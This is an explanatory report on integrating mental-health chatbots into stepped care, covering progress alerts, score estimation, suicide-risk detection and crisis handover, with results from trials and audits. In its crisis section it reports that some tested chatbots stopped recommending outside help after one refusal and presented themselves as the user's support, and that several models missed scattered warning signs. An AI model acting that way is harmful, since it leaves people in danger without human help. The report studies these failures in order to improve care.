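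People who use a chatbot may also misjudge which treatment they have tried. Suppose someone with panic attacks spends six weeks on breathing exercises that the chatbot calls CBT. A CBT therapist would have had them bring on the racing heart they fear, to learn that it passes. If a service later offers CBT, they may refuse it because they believe it has already failed. An assessor can correct this mistake by asking what the exercises involved, but only if the person reaches an assessment.

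The service has to decide whether the chatbot counts as a failed low-intensity treatment. If it doesn't, the person may have to work through guided self-help before seeing a therapist. With 8 weeks each for the chatbot and self-help, and a 12-week queue before self-help and again before therapy, therapy would begin 40 weeks after the person first opened the chatbot. If the chatbot does count, some people who would have recovered with guided self-help will take up a therapist's time. Asking each person how long they used the chatbot and what they did with it seems better than applying either rule to everyone.

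### Who should join the queue first

AI support is most likely to help during a wait when people already have a place on the waiting list and a start date, and the service doesn't remove them without speaking to them. Even if their score improves or they write that they feel better, someone should talk to them before the service takes them off the list. AI support is most likely to delay treatment when people start with the chatbot alone, feel somewhat better and have no date set for someone to check whether they need more help.

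Where people can refer themselves, as in England, they could do so on the day they start using a chatbot. Staff would then assess some people who would have recovered without the service. In the example at the start, 350 of every 1,000 users need nothing more after eight weeks, and giving each of them a 40-minute assessment would take about 230 hours of staff time. But the other 650 would each start therapy eight weeks sooner. Early referral seems worthwhile for anyone with severe depression, trauma or OCD, who is unlikely to be among the 350.

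Self-referring immediately is less clearly worthwhile for someone whose low mood is mild and recent. About half of people with a first episode of depression recover within three months (Boerema, 2017), and recovery becomes much less common after that. Such a person could reasonably try a chatbot for a few weeks before referring themselves. But the three months start when the depression begins, so someone who has already felt low for ten weeks when they download the app has little of that time left.

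Where there is no service to refer people to, a chatbot can't make anyone lose a place on a waiting list. It could still discourage people from taking up treatment that becomes available later, but that risk is much smaller than the risk to someone on a waiting list who could start therapy in June.

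## Deciding from progress data when to step up

NHS England's rule is to step patients up if they do not improve, but practitioners can use some judgement in applying it because they know the patient and can ask a supervisor. If a chatbot provides the low-intensity treatment, someone has to specify in advance which score it uses, what it compares the score with, when it compares them, and what happens next.

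"No improvement" can mean that a score has not changed enough or that it is still too high. A program that used only change would step up someone whose PHQ-9 score went from 11 to 9 but not someone whose score fell from 24 to 14. A program that used only caseness, a score of 10 or more, would do the opposite. NHS England uses caseness at the end of a course. Early in a course, change is more useful, since few people who start at 24 could be below 10 within two weeks.

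### Five kinds of rule

| Rule | Input | Threshold | Action | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed review | Scores on a set date | PHQ-9 of 10 or more, or GAD-7 of 8 or more | Offer the next step | Leaves people on a failing treatment until the date |
| Reliable deterioration | First and latest scores | Rise of 6 points (PHQ-9) or 4 (GAD-7) | Contact the person now | Misses people who stay just as ill |
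| Expected course | Scores so far, and records of similar patients | Worse than about 90% of similar patients at that point | Review the treatment, then change it or step up | Flags many people who would have recovered |
| Disengagement | Date of the last answer | For example, 14 days of silence | Find out why | Confuses recovery with giving up |
| User's request | What the person says | Any clear request | Offer an assessment by a person | Misses people who don't ask |

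A fixed review is the easiest to run because it needs only current scores, not a score from the start. But a user who is clearly not improving in week 2 carries on until week 6 or 8.

A program can check for deterioration every week, but repeated checks produce false alarms. The threshold for reliable change allows for error in only a single comparison. At each check, a person whose depression is steady has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to get worse by 6 points. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over eight checks would be 1 − 0.975⁸, or 18%. The real figure is lower because all the checks use the same first score. Asking for a second score a few days later would remove some false alarms, but it would mean a short delay for people who really are getting worse.

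The deterioration rule also can't flag anyone who starts at 22 or more on the PHQ-9, because the scale ends at 27. Most people who don't benefit from a treatment stay about as ill as they were rather than getting worse, so this rule can only supplement the others.

A low score should not be a reason to turn down someone who asks for a therapist, because the GAD-7, for example, can miss social anxiety. But a program that relies on requests alone may overlook people who don't ask because depression has convinced them that nothing will help.

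### How to calculate an expected course

An expected course is an estimate of how similar patients usually score at each point in treatment. A service can calculate one from its old records:

1. Collect the session-by-session scores of a large number of past patients.
2. Group the patients by starting score, because someone who starts at 22 has further to fall than someone who starts at 12.
3. Fit a growth curve to each group. This is a line for the average score over time, with an estimate of how widely individual patients vary around it.
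4. At each session, work out the range that should contain 80% of patients.
5. Flag any new patient whose score is above the top of that range.

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the top of the range is *m* + 1.28*s*, where *m* is the average at that session and *s* is the standard deviation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that past patients who started at 17 averaged 15 in week 2, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and 12 in week 4, with a standard deviation of 3.8. The limits are then 19.5 and 16.9. A patient who stays at 17 is on track in week 2 but not in week 4, and the deterioration rule would miss them because their score hasn't worsened.

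A chatbot's developer also has to decide whose records to use. If they come from the chatbot's own users, "on track" means doing as well as its other users. If the chatbot helps very few of them, a person could stay ill for months and still count as on track. Records from guided self-help would set a more useful standard, since people in England could have had that instead. More users would fall behind this standard, including some who were improving slowly.

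### Alerts to therapists in England

*Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety* (Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) tested alerts of this kind in eight NHS trusts. The trial randomised 77 therapists, who treated 2,233 patients over a year. About 30% of the therapists gave low-intensity treatment and the rest high-intensity therapy.

All the therapists could already see a graph of each patient's PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores. For 39 of them, the graph also showed the expected course, and a red signal appeared when either score rose above the expected range. These therapists had one day of training. They were to look at the graph with the patient at the start of every session. If there was a red signal, they were to discuss it with the patient, try to identify what was getting in the way of improvement, and take the case to their supervisor.

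The system classed 57.7% of patients in each group as not on track, although only about 10% of comparable patients should exceed its limit at any one session. Patients had two questionnaires and averaged between six and seven sessions, so they had many chances to exceed it.

| Patients not on track | Therapist saw alerts | Therapist did not |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 678 | 610 |
| Average PHQ-9 at the start | 14.5 | 15.5 |
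| Average PHQ-9 at the end | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| Reliable improvement | 60.8% | 52.0% |
| Reliable deterioration | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Dropped out | 24.6% | 24.8% |

Part of the gap in final scores existed from the start. After adjustment, the alerts lowered PHQ-9 scores by about one point more in patients who were not on track than in those who were (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.8). They made no clear difference for patients who were on track. The difference in reliable improvement could be due to chance once the analysis allows for some therapists being better than others. The result for deterioration is firmer, with the alerts preventing about one case of reliable worsening for every 22 patients not on track.

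This is a worthwhile benefit from a day's training. However, the therapists were volunteers, and Delgadillo and colleagues didn't record how closely the therapists followed the procedure or how patients were doing after treatment ended. Differences between therapists accounted for about 11% of the variation in outcomes, considerably more than the alerts did.

The trial tested whether an alert helps a therapist repair a patient's current treatment. It did not test stepping up, since none of its patients had treatment from two different therapists, as someone moving from guided self-help to high-intensity therapy normally would.

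### Changing treatment before it fails

In *Proof of Concept for an Adaptive Treatment Strategy to Prevent Failures*, Forsell, Jernelöv and colleagues (2019) tested a single prediction made early enough to leave time to change treatment. Their Swedish trial studied 251 people in a nine-week online CBT programme for insomnia, each with a therapist who spent up to 15 minutes a week writing to them. In week 4, an algorithm classed 102 patients as at risk of failure, defined as neither improving by at least 8 points on the 28-point Insomnia Severity Index nor finishing with a score below 8.

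The researchers randomly assigned half of these 102 patients to continue treatment as before and the rest to have a phone interview of about 30 minutes. In the interview, the therapist asked what was making the treatment difficult and agreed changes with the patient, such as phone support, printed materials or more reminders. The therapist could intensify the treatment but not add new content.

Of the 50 at-risk patients whose treatment stayed the same, 32 (64%) failed to benefit. Of the 49 whose treatment was adapted, about 18 (37%) failed to benefit, a figure calculated from the trial's odds ratio of 0.33. Adapting treatment took about 70 minutes of extra therapist time per patient, or roughly four hours for each failure avoided.

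That is a much larger effect than in the English trial, though insomnia is a narrower problem and the researchers excluded people with depression. The therapists knew which patients the algorithm predicted would fail, which may have led them to try harder. The researchers did not follow up with patients after the programme ended.

#### How accurate the prediction was

In a later paper, *Clinically sufficient classification accuracy and key predictors of treatment failure*, Forsell, Jernelöv and colleagues (2022) checked the algorithm against the outcomes of patients whose treatment had not changed.

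| | Failed | Benefited |
|---|---|---|
| Classed as at risk | 32 | 18 |
| Classed as not at risk | 34 | 115 |

The table leaves out the at-risk patients who had adapted treatment, so it understates how well the algorithm detected failures. If those patients would otherwise have failed at the same rate as the 50 whose treatment stayed the same, the algorithm identified about 66% of failures and correctly classified about 76% of the other patients as not at risk. This was accurate enough to be useful because a mistaken alert led only to a phone call and some extra support.

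Patients' reports from the first three weeks predicted treatment failure much better than their reports from before treatment. At least for insomnia, this favours starting people on a light treatment and checking early over trying to sort them at the first assessment. Treatment was more likely to fail for patients who doubted it or weren't doing the homework, and a chatbot could ask about both.

A program could not simply copy the algorithm, though. Patients' own answers were enough for only 25 of the 199 classifications, and nearly all the rest also used the therapist's ratings of factors such as the patient's activity and attitude to homework. A statistical model with only the patients' answers explained 47% of the variation in failure, compared with 56% when it also included therapists' ratings and 38% with insomnia scores alone. Forsell and colleagues fitted these models to the same 200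 or so patients, so the models would probably predict less well for new patients. Still, it seems possible to do without the therapist's ratings.

It is less clear that a program can work without a therapist to respond to its alerts. In both trials, the alert went to someone who was already treating the patient and had time to act. Neither trial tested a program that only notifies users that they are not improving and suggests that they look for a therapist.

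### What 10,000 users would require

Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot and treatment is on course to fail for 30% of them. An alert flags 70% of those users (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 75% of the others unflagged (its specificity). These numbers are invented, but the alert's accuracy is close to that of the Swedish algorithm.

- Of the 3,000 people heading for failure, the program flags 2,100 and misses 900.
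- Of the 7,000 others, it flags 1,750 by mistake and clears 5,250.

The service therefore gets 3,850 alerts, and 55% of them are correct. If every alert leads to a half-hour call, the calls take 1,925 hours. Spread over the 12 weeks in which the 10,000 people start, that is about 160 hours a week, enough work for eight practitioners who each spend 20 hours a week on the phone.

Therapy would take far more time. If half of the 2,100 correctly flagged people accept it and have ten sessions each, the service must provide 10,500 sessions. Twelve or thirteen therapists who each see 20 patients a week would need about a year to do this. Without those therapists, the service could not treat these people even if a more accurate alert identified them sooner.

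The developer can make the alert stricter or more lenient, but each setting has its own cost.

| Sensitivity and specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Missed | Hours of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 1,500 | 700 | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| 70% and 75% | 2,100 | 1,750 | 900 | 1,925 |
| 85% and 55% | 2,550 | 3,150 | 450 | 2,850 |

The right setting depends on what happens to the people the alert misses. If everyone has a review in week 8, the review finds the 900 four weeks later than an alert in week 4 would have. Without a review, the service may never find them. A service with a reliable review can therefore use a strict alert.

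The share of false alerts also depends on how many users are failing. If only 10% were, the same program would produce 700 true alerts and 2,250 false ones, so about three in four calls would go to people who didn't need them. Many users of a chatbot open to the public may have mild problems that would pass anyway.

Safety alerts add to this. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week pilot of a chatbot made by the company Spring Health. Ten of the 125 participants (8%) triggered an alert, and clinicians had to review each flagged conversation within two hours. The pilot had excluded people with recent thoughts of suicide or self-harm. At the same rate, 10,000 users would trigger 800 alerts in two weeks.

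### What an AI service usually lacks

People in both trials had a first score, a record under their own name and a therapist, but someone who opens a chatbot at home may have none of these.

Without a first score, a program can't measure change. It can request a PHQ-9 before the first conversation, but some people will skip it and others will leave. For those who skip it, the program can still request one in week 2 and run a fixed review later, but it will have no measure of improvement or decline before week 2.

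Missing responses are a bigger problem because they are so common. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of eight digital health studies with more than 100,000 participants, half of whom had stopped taking part after 5.5 days. In another study it cites, people whose depression didn't improve stopped filling in the PHQ-9 sooner than those who got better, so the answers a program receives will make its users look healthier than they are. In the Spring Health pilot, 95% of participants stayed for the full two weeks, but they could earn up to $275.

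Some people stop using an app because they have recovered. A practitioner can phone to check, but an app that has just a username can only send a notification, which someone who has given up on the app is likely to ignore. A rule for responding to disengagement therefore needs users' phone numbers and permission to call, which many people who value a chatbot's anonymity won't want to give.

A program also needs a way to tell whether the same person answered in week 1 and week 6. People can use many chatbots without an account, and families share devices. If the program can't link conversations to the same person, it can still respond to a request or a high score today, but it can't detect that someone has been unwell for two months.

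A chatbot that has a person's history will not necessarily act on it. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT conversations of 766 adults in the US, UK and Canada who had filled in the PHQ-8, the PHQ-9 without the question about self-harm. People who scored 10 or more asked for support about twice as often as the others. Yet in conversations about health, ChatGPT directed them to professional help at almost the same rate (16.9%, against 16.0% for people with lower scores). Each message may look ordinary by itself, and the pattern appears only over weeks or months.

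Many people also use more than one chatbot. Lo, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* that 66.2% of 511 young psychiatric outpatients in Hong Kong had already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional concerns. Their average age was 15, so the figure may not apply to adults. A clinic that gave such a patient its own chatbot would see only part of what they tell AI systems. A patient who stops using the clinic's chatbot may have recovered, given up or gone back to ChatGPT.

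#### Who sets the threshold

A company that charges a subscription loses income when it sends a user to a therapist, and it also sets the rule for who goes. Raising the PHQ-9 threshold from 10 to 15 would produce fewer alerts, and users probably wouldn't notice. A company that also sells therapy, such as Talkspace, has the opposite incentive and might step up people who don't need it.

Publishing the rule would help with both. An outside check would also help. Researchers could contact a random sample of users, including silent ones, and compare how they are doing with what the program decided about them. A health service that pays for a chatbot could require this, but it would be hard to require it of an app that people download themselves.

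### Estimating scores from conversation

If people won't fill in questionnaires, software might estimate their scores from what they write. This would add no work for the user and could produce an estimate after every conversation. But it would not help with people who have stopped using the service, because they no longer write anything.

Tieleman and colleagues trained a language model to predict people's PHQ-9 scores from their first week of messages with Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash. They used data from 3,953 people who had filled in the PHQ-9 before their first conversation and exchanged at least ten messages that week. They tested the model on 422 users whose data was not used in training.

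On average, its estimates were 4.0 points from the true score. By a rough calculation, giving every user the average score of 16 would be wrong by about 5 points, so its estimates were only about 1 point closer.

The model was better at separating people who were at caseness from those who weren't. Its AUC was 0.88, so if we pick one person from each group at random, the model gives the person at caseness the higher score 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It identified 92% of the people at caseness and correctly cleared 64% of the others. But about 80% of the test group were at caseness, and so were a third of the people the model cleared, so a service could not use such a result to decide that someone has recovered.

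The model's estimates also tend towards the middle of the scale. Of the 127 people with severe depression, it placed only 51 (40%) in the severe range and most of the others one range lower. It would often underestimate the severity of depression in people whom NHS England wants to go straight to a therapist.

The decision to step up depends on how a person's score changes, which the study did not test because each user had only one true score. Measuring change would combine the errors of two estimates. If those errors were independent and as large as in this study, a score would have to change by about 13 points before we could tell the change from error, compared with 6 for the questionnaire. The errors may partly cancel out, because someone who tends to write gloomily will do so both times. But the model's estimates are also pulled towards the middle, which would hide some real change.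 Tieleman and colleagues say that the model needs testing on changes within the same person before anyone uses it for alerts. They all work for Slingshot AI and hold shares in it.

Ordinary ChatGPT conversations barely predict who is at caseness. Sehgal and colleagues' best model had an AUC of 0.59. It found 49% of the people at caseness, and only 34% of those it flagged were at caseness, compared with 25% of all participants. Ash's users had come to talk about their mental health, whereas people at caseness discussed mental health in only 5.7% of their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers conclude that nobody should use such histories for screening.

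#### Different people and different raters

Neither result shows whether these methods work equally well for everyone. Tieleman and colleagues leave performance in different groups to later work, but they cite a reason for concern. The estimates from a model trained on White people's Facebook posts correlated with depression scores at 0.39 in other White people and at 0.13 in Black people. A service that relied on such a model could miss more Black users who needed to step up.

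Testing whether a model detects depression equally well across groups takes much larger samples than most researchers have. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) compared groups in a widely used set of interviews that included nine African American and three Hispanic participants with depression. If a model misses one more of the three Hispanic participants, its sensitivity for that group falls by 33 percentage points.

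The choice of model matters too. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on PHQ-8 questionnaires that models filled in from interview transcripts. Some instructions told the models to count only what the participant had explicitly reported, and others told them to use tone and word choice as well. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, found a similar problem when models rated chatbots' replies for qualities such as empathy. Newer models gave the same replies lower scores than older ones. If a company updated its rating model halfway through someone's treatment, the person could suddenly seem to get better or worse because of the update. To avoid this, the company would have to keep the old model until the treatment ended or rescore the earlier conversations with the new one.

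#### Asking instead

A chatbot can ask the PHQ-9's nine questions. *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested one that does so by text or voice and explains any question the person finds unclear. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of assessment by chatbots and other AI. In one of them, 168 of the 222 people (76%) who used a chatbot called Tabatha completed its PHQ-9. They were asked only once, and weekly requests would probably get fewer answers.

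A service that changes the wording of a questionnaire can't assume that the usual thresholds still apply. Another study in the review compared ChatGPT-generated versions of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 with the originals in 200 people. The new versions agreed well with the originals, with AUCs of 0.96 for depression and 0.86 for anxiety, but the best cut-off for the anxiety version was 6.5 instead of the usual 8.

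Estimates from conversation could still help the program decide when to offer the questionnaire. If someone who scored 8 last week starts writing about sleepless nights and missed work, the program could offer it that day instead of waiting until Sunday. If the estimate was wrong, the user would lose only the two minutes spent answering.

### A specimen protocol

The protocol below is for adults with depression or anxiety who start with a chatbot in a place that has a service to step up to, such as England. It combines the five rules, and staff act on the alerts. Mentions of suicide or immediate danger need a separate, much faster procedure.

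| When | What happens | Tested or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The user fills in a PHQ-9 and GAD-7 and gives a phone number and permission to call | Questionnaires tested in trials of AI support; consent to calls untested |
| Start | The program asks about trauma, social anxiety and OCD, and advises anyone with these or severe depression to see a clinician first | Untested |
| Start | The user joins the queue for treatment and keeps the place while using the chatbot | Tested with human-supported self-help for OCD; untested with AI |
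| Every week | The user repeats both questionnaires | Tested with paid participants; untested without payment |
| Any week | If a score has risen by the reliable amount, the program asks again within three days, and a practitioner phones if the rise is still there | Untested |
| Week 4 | If a score is above the expected range for guided self-help, a practitioner phones for half an hour and adapts the support or brings treatment forward | Similar alerts tested with therapists; untested with AI |
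| Week 6 | If either score is at caseness, the service confirms the offer of treatment and gives a date | Review and offer tested after therapist-led online CBT for children with OCD; untested with AI |
| After 7 days of silence | The program sends one message with a link to the questionnaires | Untested |
| After 14 days of silence | A practitioner phones, and the service keeps the person's place and records the outcome as unknown | Untested |
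| Any time | A user who asks for a person gets an assessment, whatever their score | Untested with AI |
| Any time | If the conversation suggests a change, the program offers an extra questionnaire but makes no other decision | Untested |

The protocol as a whole is also untested. Its thresholds come from services where trained staff deliver treatment, and the best week for a review may differ for a chatbot. In a service with long queues, the review could come earlier with little downside.

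A user might start with a PHQ-9 score of 17, score 16 in week 2 and return to 17 in week 4. The week 4 score is just over the range set by the invented limits above, so a practitioner phones and learns that the user has been talking to the chatbot every evening about a dispute at work and has not tried any of the exercises. They agree on two activities for the coming week. By week 6 the score is 13, an improvement too small to count as reliable, and the service confirms a date for therapy. If the user had stopped answering in week 3, the practitioner would have phoned for the same reason, but about a week later than in the first case and with less information.

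Under this protocol, the chatbot is no longer fully unsupervised, even though no clinician reads the conversations. Software checks every user's progress, and staff step in when it flags someone or when a user asks for help or goes silent. The protocol requires much less staff time than guiding every user, but more than most companies that sell directly to the public now provide.

Researchers could test the week 4 call without waiting for a trial of the whole protocol. They could randomise flagged users to either a call from a practitioner or an automated message with the same advice, then compare how many in each group are still at caseness two months later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 64% to 50%, they would need about 200 flagged users per group. If the program flags 38.5% of users, as in the example, about 1,040 people would have to start the program, plus enough to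 replace those who stop responding.

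## Crisis signals, handover and responsibility

The specimen protocol left out mentions of suicide because they need a faster response than a review in week 4 or a phone call after 14 days of silence. A depressed person who isn't improving loses two weeks if nobody notices for that long, but a response two weeks after someone writes that they intend to kill themselves may come too late. Rules for slow non-response also compare scores over time, whereas a single sentence can signal danger, even from a person whose scores have improved all month. A chatbot therefore has to check every message for danger, whatever the questionnaires show.

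### Why clinicians should not sort people by risk

NHS England tells clinicians not to classify patients as being at low, medium or high risk of suicide. Among people who died by suicide while in contact with mental health services, staff had rated four in five as low risk at their last contact. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a similar finding that, of 1,538 people who died within a year of contact with services, staff had judged 88% to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact.

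The ratings could still have been informative despite these figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff rate 500 of 10,000 patients as high risk and the other 9,500 as low risk, and that 2 of the 500 and 8 of the 9,500 die by suicide. High-risk patients are then nearly five times as likely to die as low-risk patients. But four in five of the deaths are in the low-risk group, because it is so much larger, and 498 of the 500 high-risk patients survive. A service that helped only the high-risk group would miss most of the people who die.

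NHS England therefore wants clinicians to make a safety plan with every patient. The plan is a short personal list of warning signs, things that have helped before, and people and services to contact in a crisis. Clinicians should still take a worrying answer to a risk question seriously, but they should not treat a reassuring one as proof that the patient will be safe.

Many chatbots rely on classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories such as "risk" and "no risk". A classifier can detect that someone has just written about wanting to die, but it is much harder to predict which of the users who wrote nothing like that will later attempt suicide. The service should therefore act when a classifier flags a message, but should never treat the absence of a flag as a reason to withdraw help or move someone down a queue. A chatbot could also help every user write a safety plan in the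 first week, which doesn't require a classifier.

Clinicians often disagree about how severe a risk is. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated simulated conversations between patients and AI. When two of them rated the same conversation, they chose the same level of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time. Risk ratings from a program trained on such judgments can't be much more certain than the judgments themselves.

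### Fifteen people in 10,000

Suppose 15 of a chatbot's 10,000 users are in danger this week, and a detector flags 90% of them and 1% of the other users.

- True alarms: 15 × 0.90 = 13.5, or about 14.
- False alarms: 9,985 × 0.01 = 99.85, or about 100.

About one alarm in eight is correct, and the detector misses one or two people. As with the alerts for slow non-response, the share of correct alarms depends on how common the problem is.

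| People in danger among 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Missed | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14 | 100 | 1–2 | 12% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 10 | 48% |
| 500 | 450 | 95 | 50 | 83% |

A therapy chatbot probably has a larger share of users in danger than a general-purpose one, so the same detector would raise fewer false alarms for each true one but would also miss more people.

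The first row matches a real estimate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that include explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages. It gave no newer figures in its February and May 2026 updates. The February update, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), says that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the 0.15% rate has stayed the same, about 1.35 million of them show such signs.

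At that scale, the detector in the example would raise about 1.2 million true alarms and 9 million false ones every week. Reviewing each for five minutes would take more than 20,000 full-time staff. OpenAI can set its system to raise fewer alarms, but it would miss more people. The company acknowledges this trade-off and warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably. The 0.15% also leaves out anyone who hides their intentions and includes people who will never attempt suicide.

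Whether 100 false alarms are a problem depends on what happens after each one. If the chatbot asks whether the person is thinking of suicide, they can answer in seconds. An unexpected visit from the police could frighten someone badly and make them never mention such thoughts again. So it makes sense for the chatbot to ask first. If 90% of the people in danger say yes and 90% of the others say no, staff will have about 12 true alarms and 10 false ones to follow up, which is manageable. Since a "no" doesn't prove that someone is safe, the chatbot should still offer people who say no a safety plan and a way to reach a person.

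### How current models respond

We now learn little from testing chatbots with a single message, because nearly every model passes. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026, each beginning with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The chatbots always recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply.

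The simulated user then refused up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. In all five cases where the researchers tested two versions of the same chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner.

Good care takes more than persistence. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about their safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. A trained helper would next find out why the person doesn't want to call, but almost none of the chatbots did. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 2% asked what was stopping the user. Chatbots that dropped the referral early also tended to present themselves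 as the user's support, which may be comforting but leaves the user without anyone who can come in person.

Peart and colleagues tested a less obvious situation, in which the user never states a crisis. With three community mental health support workers, they wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, such as what to cook with an egg and some pasta. They added five remarks suggesting depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or one every five turns. Two of the support workers set the minimum acceptable reply for each scenario, and they hardly lowered it when the remarks were spread out.

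| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out | Suggested some support, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 scored 3%, but the last column shows that in the other 97% of conversations it usually suggested some support, though less firmly than the support workers wanted. Another Claude model graded the replies, which could favour the two Claude models, but a researcher who graded 80 replies by hand closely agreed with its grades.

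GPT-5.5 also had the highest overall score in K-Bench, which tested 33 models in simulated conversations of up to 20 turns about a patient's mental health. A model can evidently do well when distress is the topic but badly when it comes up in passing during a task such as finding a recipe or planning a trip. Even in K-Bench, models did worst at exploring risk. They averaged 79.9 out of 100 for asking the questions that show how serious a situation is, compared with 99.8 for clinical judgement. Two of K-Bench's authors did this work at a company, Kivira Health.

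OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to catch warning signs scattered across conversations. It uses "safety summaries", short notes that carry these signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. In the company's own tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting figure, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

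Peart et al. and Nepal et al. tested the models directly, without the extra instructions and filters that consumer apps may add. ChatGPT itself may therefore do better than GPT-5.5 did in the table. All these users were also simulated, so the tests can't show whether a real person would have accepted help.

### Which messages should lead to action

*Identifying critical areas for safer mental health chatbot interactions* (Bolpagni, Fietta and colleagues) reports an eDelphi study, an online survey in rounds in which experts see the group's earlier answers before they answer again. The experts tried to agree on what a chatbot should watch for and how it should respond. Of the 336 invited, 52 took part and 39 completed both rounds. They agreed on 14 areas and a minimum response to each.

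| Minimum response | Areas |
|---|---|
| Give emergency contact details | Suicidal thoughts; suicidal intent or attempts; harassment and abuse |
| Suggest a mental health professional | Psychotic symptoms; violence towards others; self-harm; eating disorders; bullying; depressive symptoms; substance addiction; post-traumatic stress symptoms; behavioural addictions |
| Offer self-help techniques | Anxiety symptoms |
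| Listen with empathy | Isolation |

The strongest response on the panel's scale is to give the user a phone number. Nothing on the scale requires anyone to answer the call, so a chatbot could follow it fully without any user reaching a human.

The list also fits English stepped care poorly. The panel would have chatbots suggest a professional to anyone with depressive symptoms, although guided self-help is a normal first treatment for less severe depression. The list also gives suicidal thoughts and suicidal intent the same response, while NHS England treats them differently. Suicidal thoughts are often part of depression and should not exclude anyone from NHS Talking Therapies, but people with clear plans or intent need a more specialist service.

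Nearly all the panellists were Italian and most were early-career clinical psychologists, so another panel might well have reached different conclusions. The paper is also inconsistent about psychosis. According to the text, the panel dropped psychotic symptoms because a chatbot can't detect them reliably, but the final table ranks them third.

Models usually recommend professional help when someone describes a disorder and asks what to do. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models descriptions of 19 situations, from panic disorder to recent bereavement, written as if by a clinician, a relative or the person affected. The models advised seeing a professional in 95% of replies to patients and relatives and 66% of replies to clinicians. Their suggestions were often sensible. For social anxiety disorder, 92% of the relevant replies recommended CBT, and for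 ordinary stress the models mostly suggested little or nothing.

But people can't tell from advice that appears in 95% of replies whether their own case is urgent. Whether they get that advice also depends on how they ask. In real conversations about health, ChatGPT directed people with probable depression to professional help only about 17% of the time. Those users had not usually neatly summarized their symptoms and asked for a recommendation. The *Curbside Chatbots* audit did not test emergencies, and each exchange ended after one reply.

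### From alarm to handover

In a handover, a named human service accepts responsibility for the person. Suppose a man using his local therapy service's chatbot writes at 11 p.m. on a Saturday that he doesn't think he can keep himself safe.

The service should have asked for his consent when he signed up, at a calmer moment. He could then have chosen whom it might contact and learned when it would act without his agreement, for instance if his life were in immediate danger. This matters because the people at greatest risk may be the least willing to have a chatbot involve others. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. The more serious their problems were, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate in a crisis. If escalation surprises such users, they may say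 less next time or switch to a chatbot that never escalates.

The service then needs to know who and where he is. It has his name and phone number, but he may not be at home, so the chatbot asks for his location. A chatbot that has only a username can't complete this step unless the user chooses to identify himself.

Next, the system sends the crisis team a short note with his exact words, the time he wrote them, his phone number, his safety plan and whether anyone is with him. Months of transcripts would take too long to read and reveal far more than the team needs. An AI summary alone would be risky. OpenAI's safety summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in its own evaluation, so some evidently contained mistakes.

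Someone on the crisis team must then reply that they have the case and say when they will call. Until that reply arrives, the therapy service remains responsible and the chatbot keeps talking with the patient. The therapy service can't just move the patient to the front of its own queue, because NHS England would send someone with clear intent to a different service. It therefore needs an agreement with the crisis team before it offers anyone the chatbot.

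Suppose a chatbot user is in crisis on a Saturday night, when his therapy service is closed. In England, he can phone NHS 111 at any hour and choose the mental health option, and the chatbot could start that call for him. If he is in immediate danger, he needs 999. The worst arrangement would be an alert that sits in an inbox until Monday while he believes help is on its way. A service that wants its own staff to answer at all times must cover 168 hours a week, which takes four or five full-time people before allowing for holidays and sickness, even if no alerts arrive. Small companies would have to share such a team.

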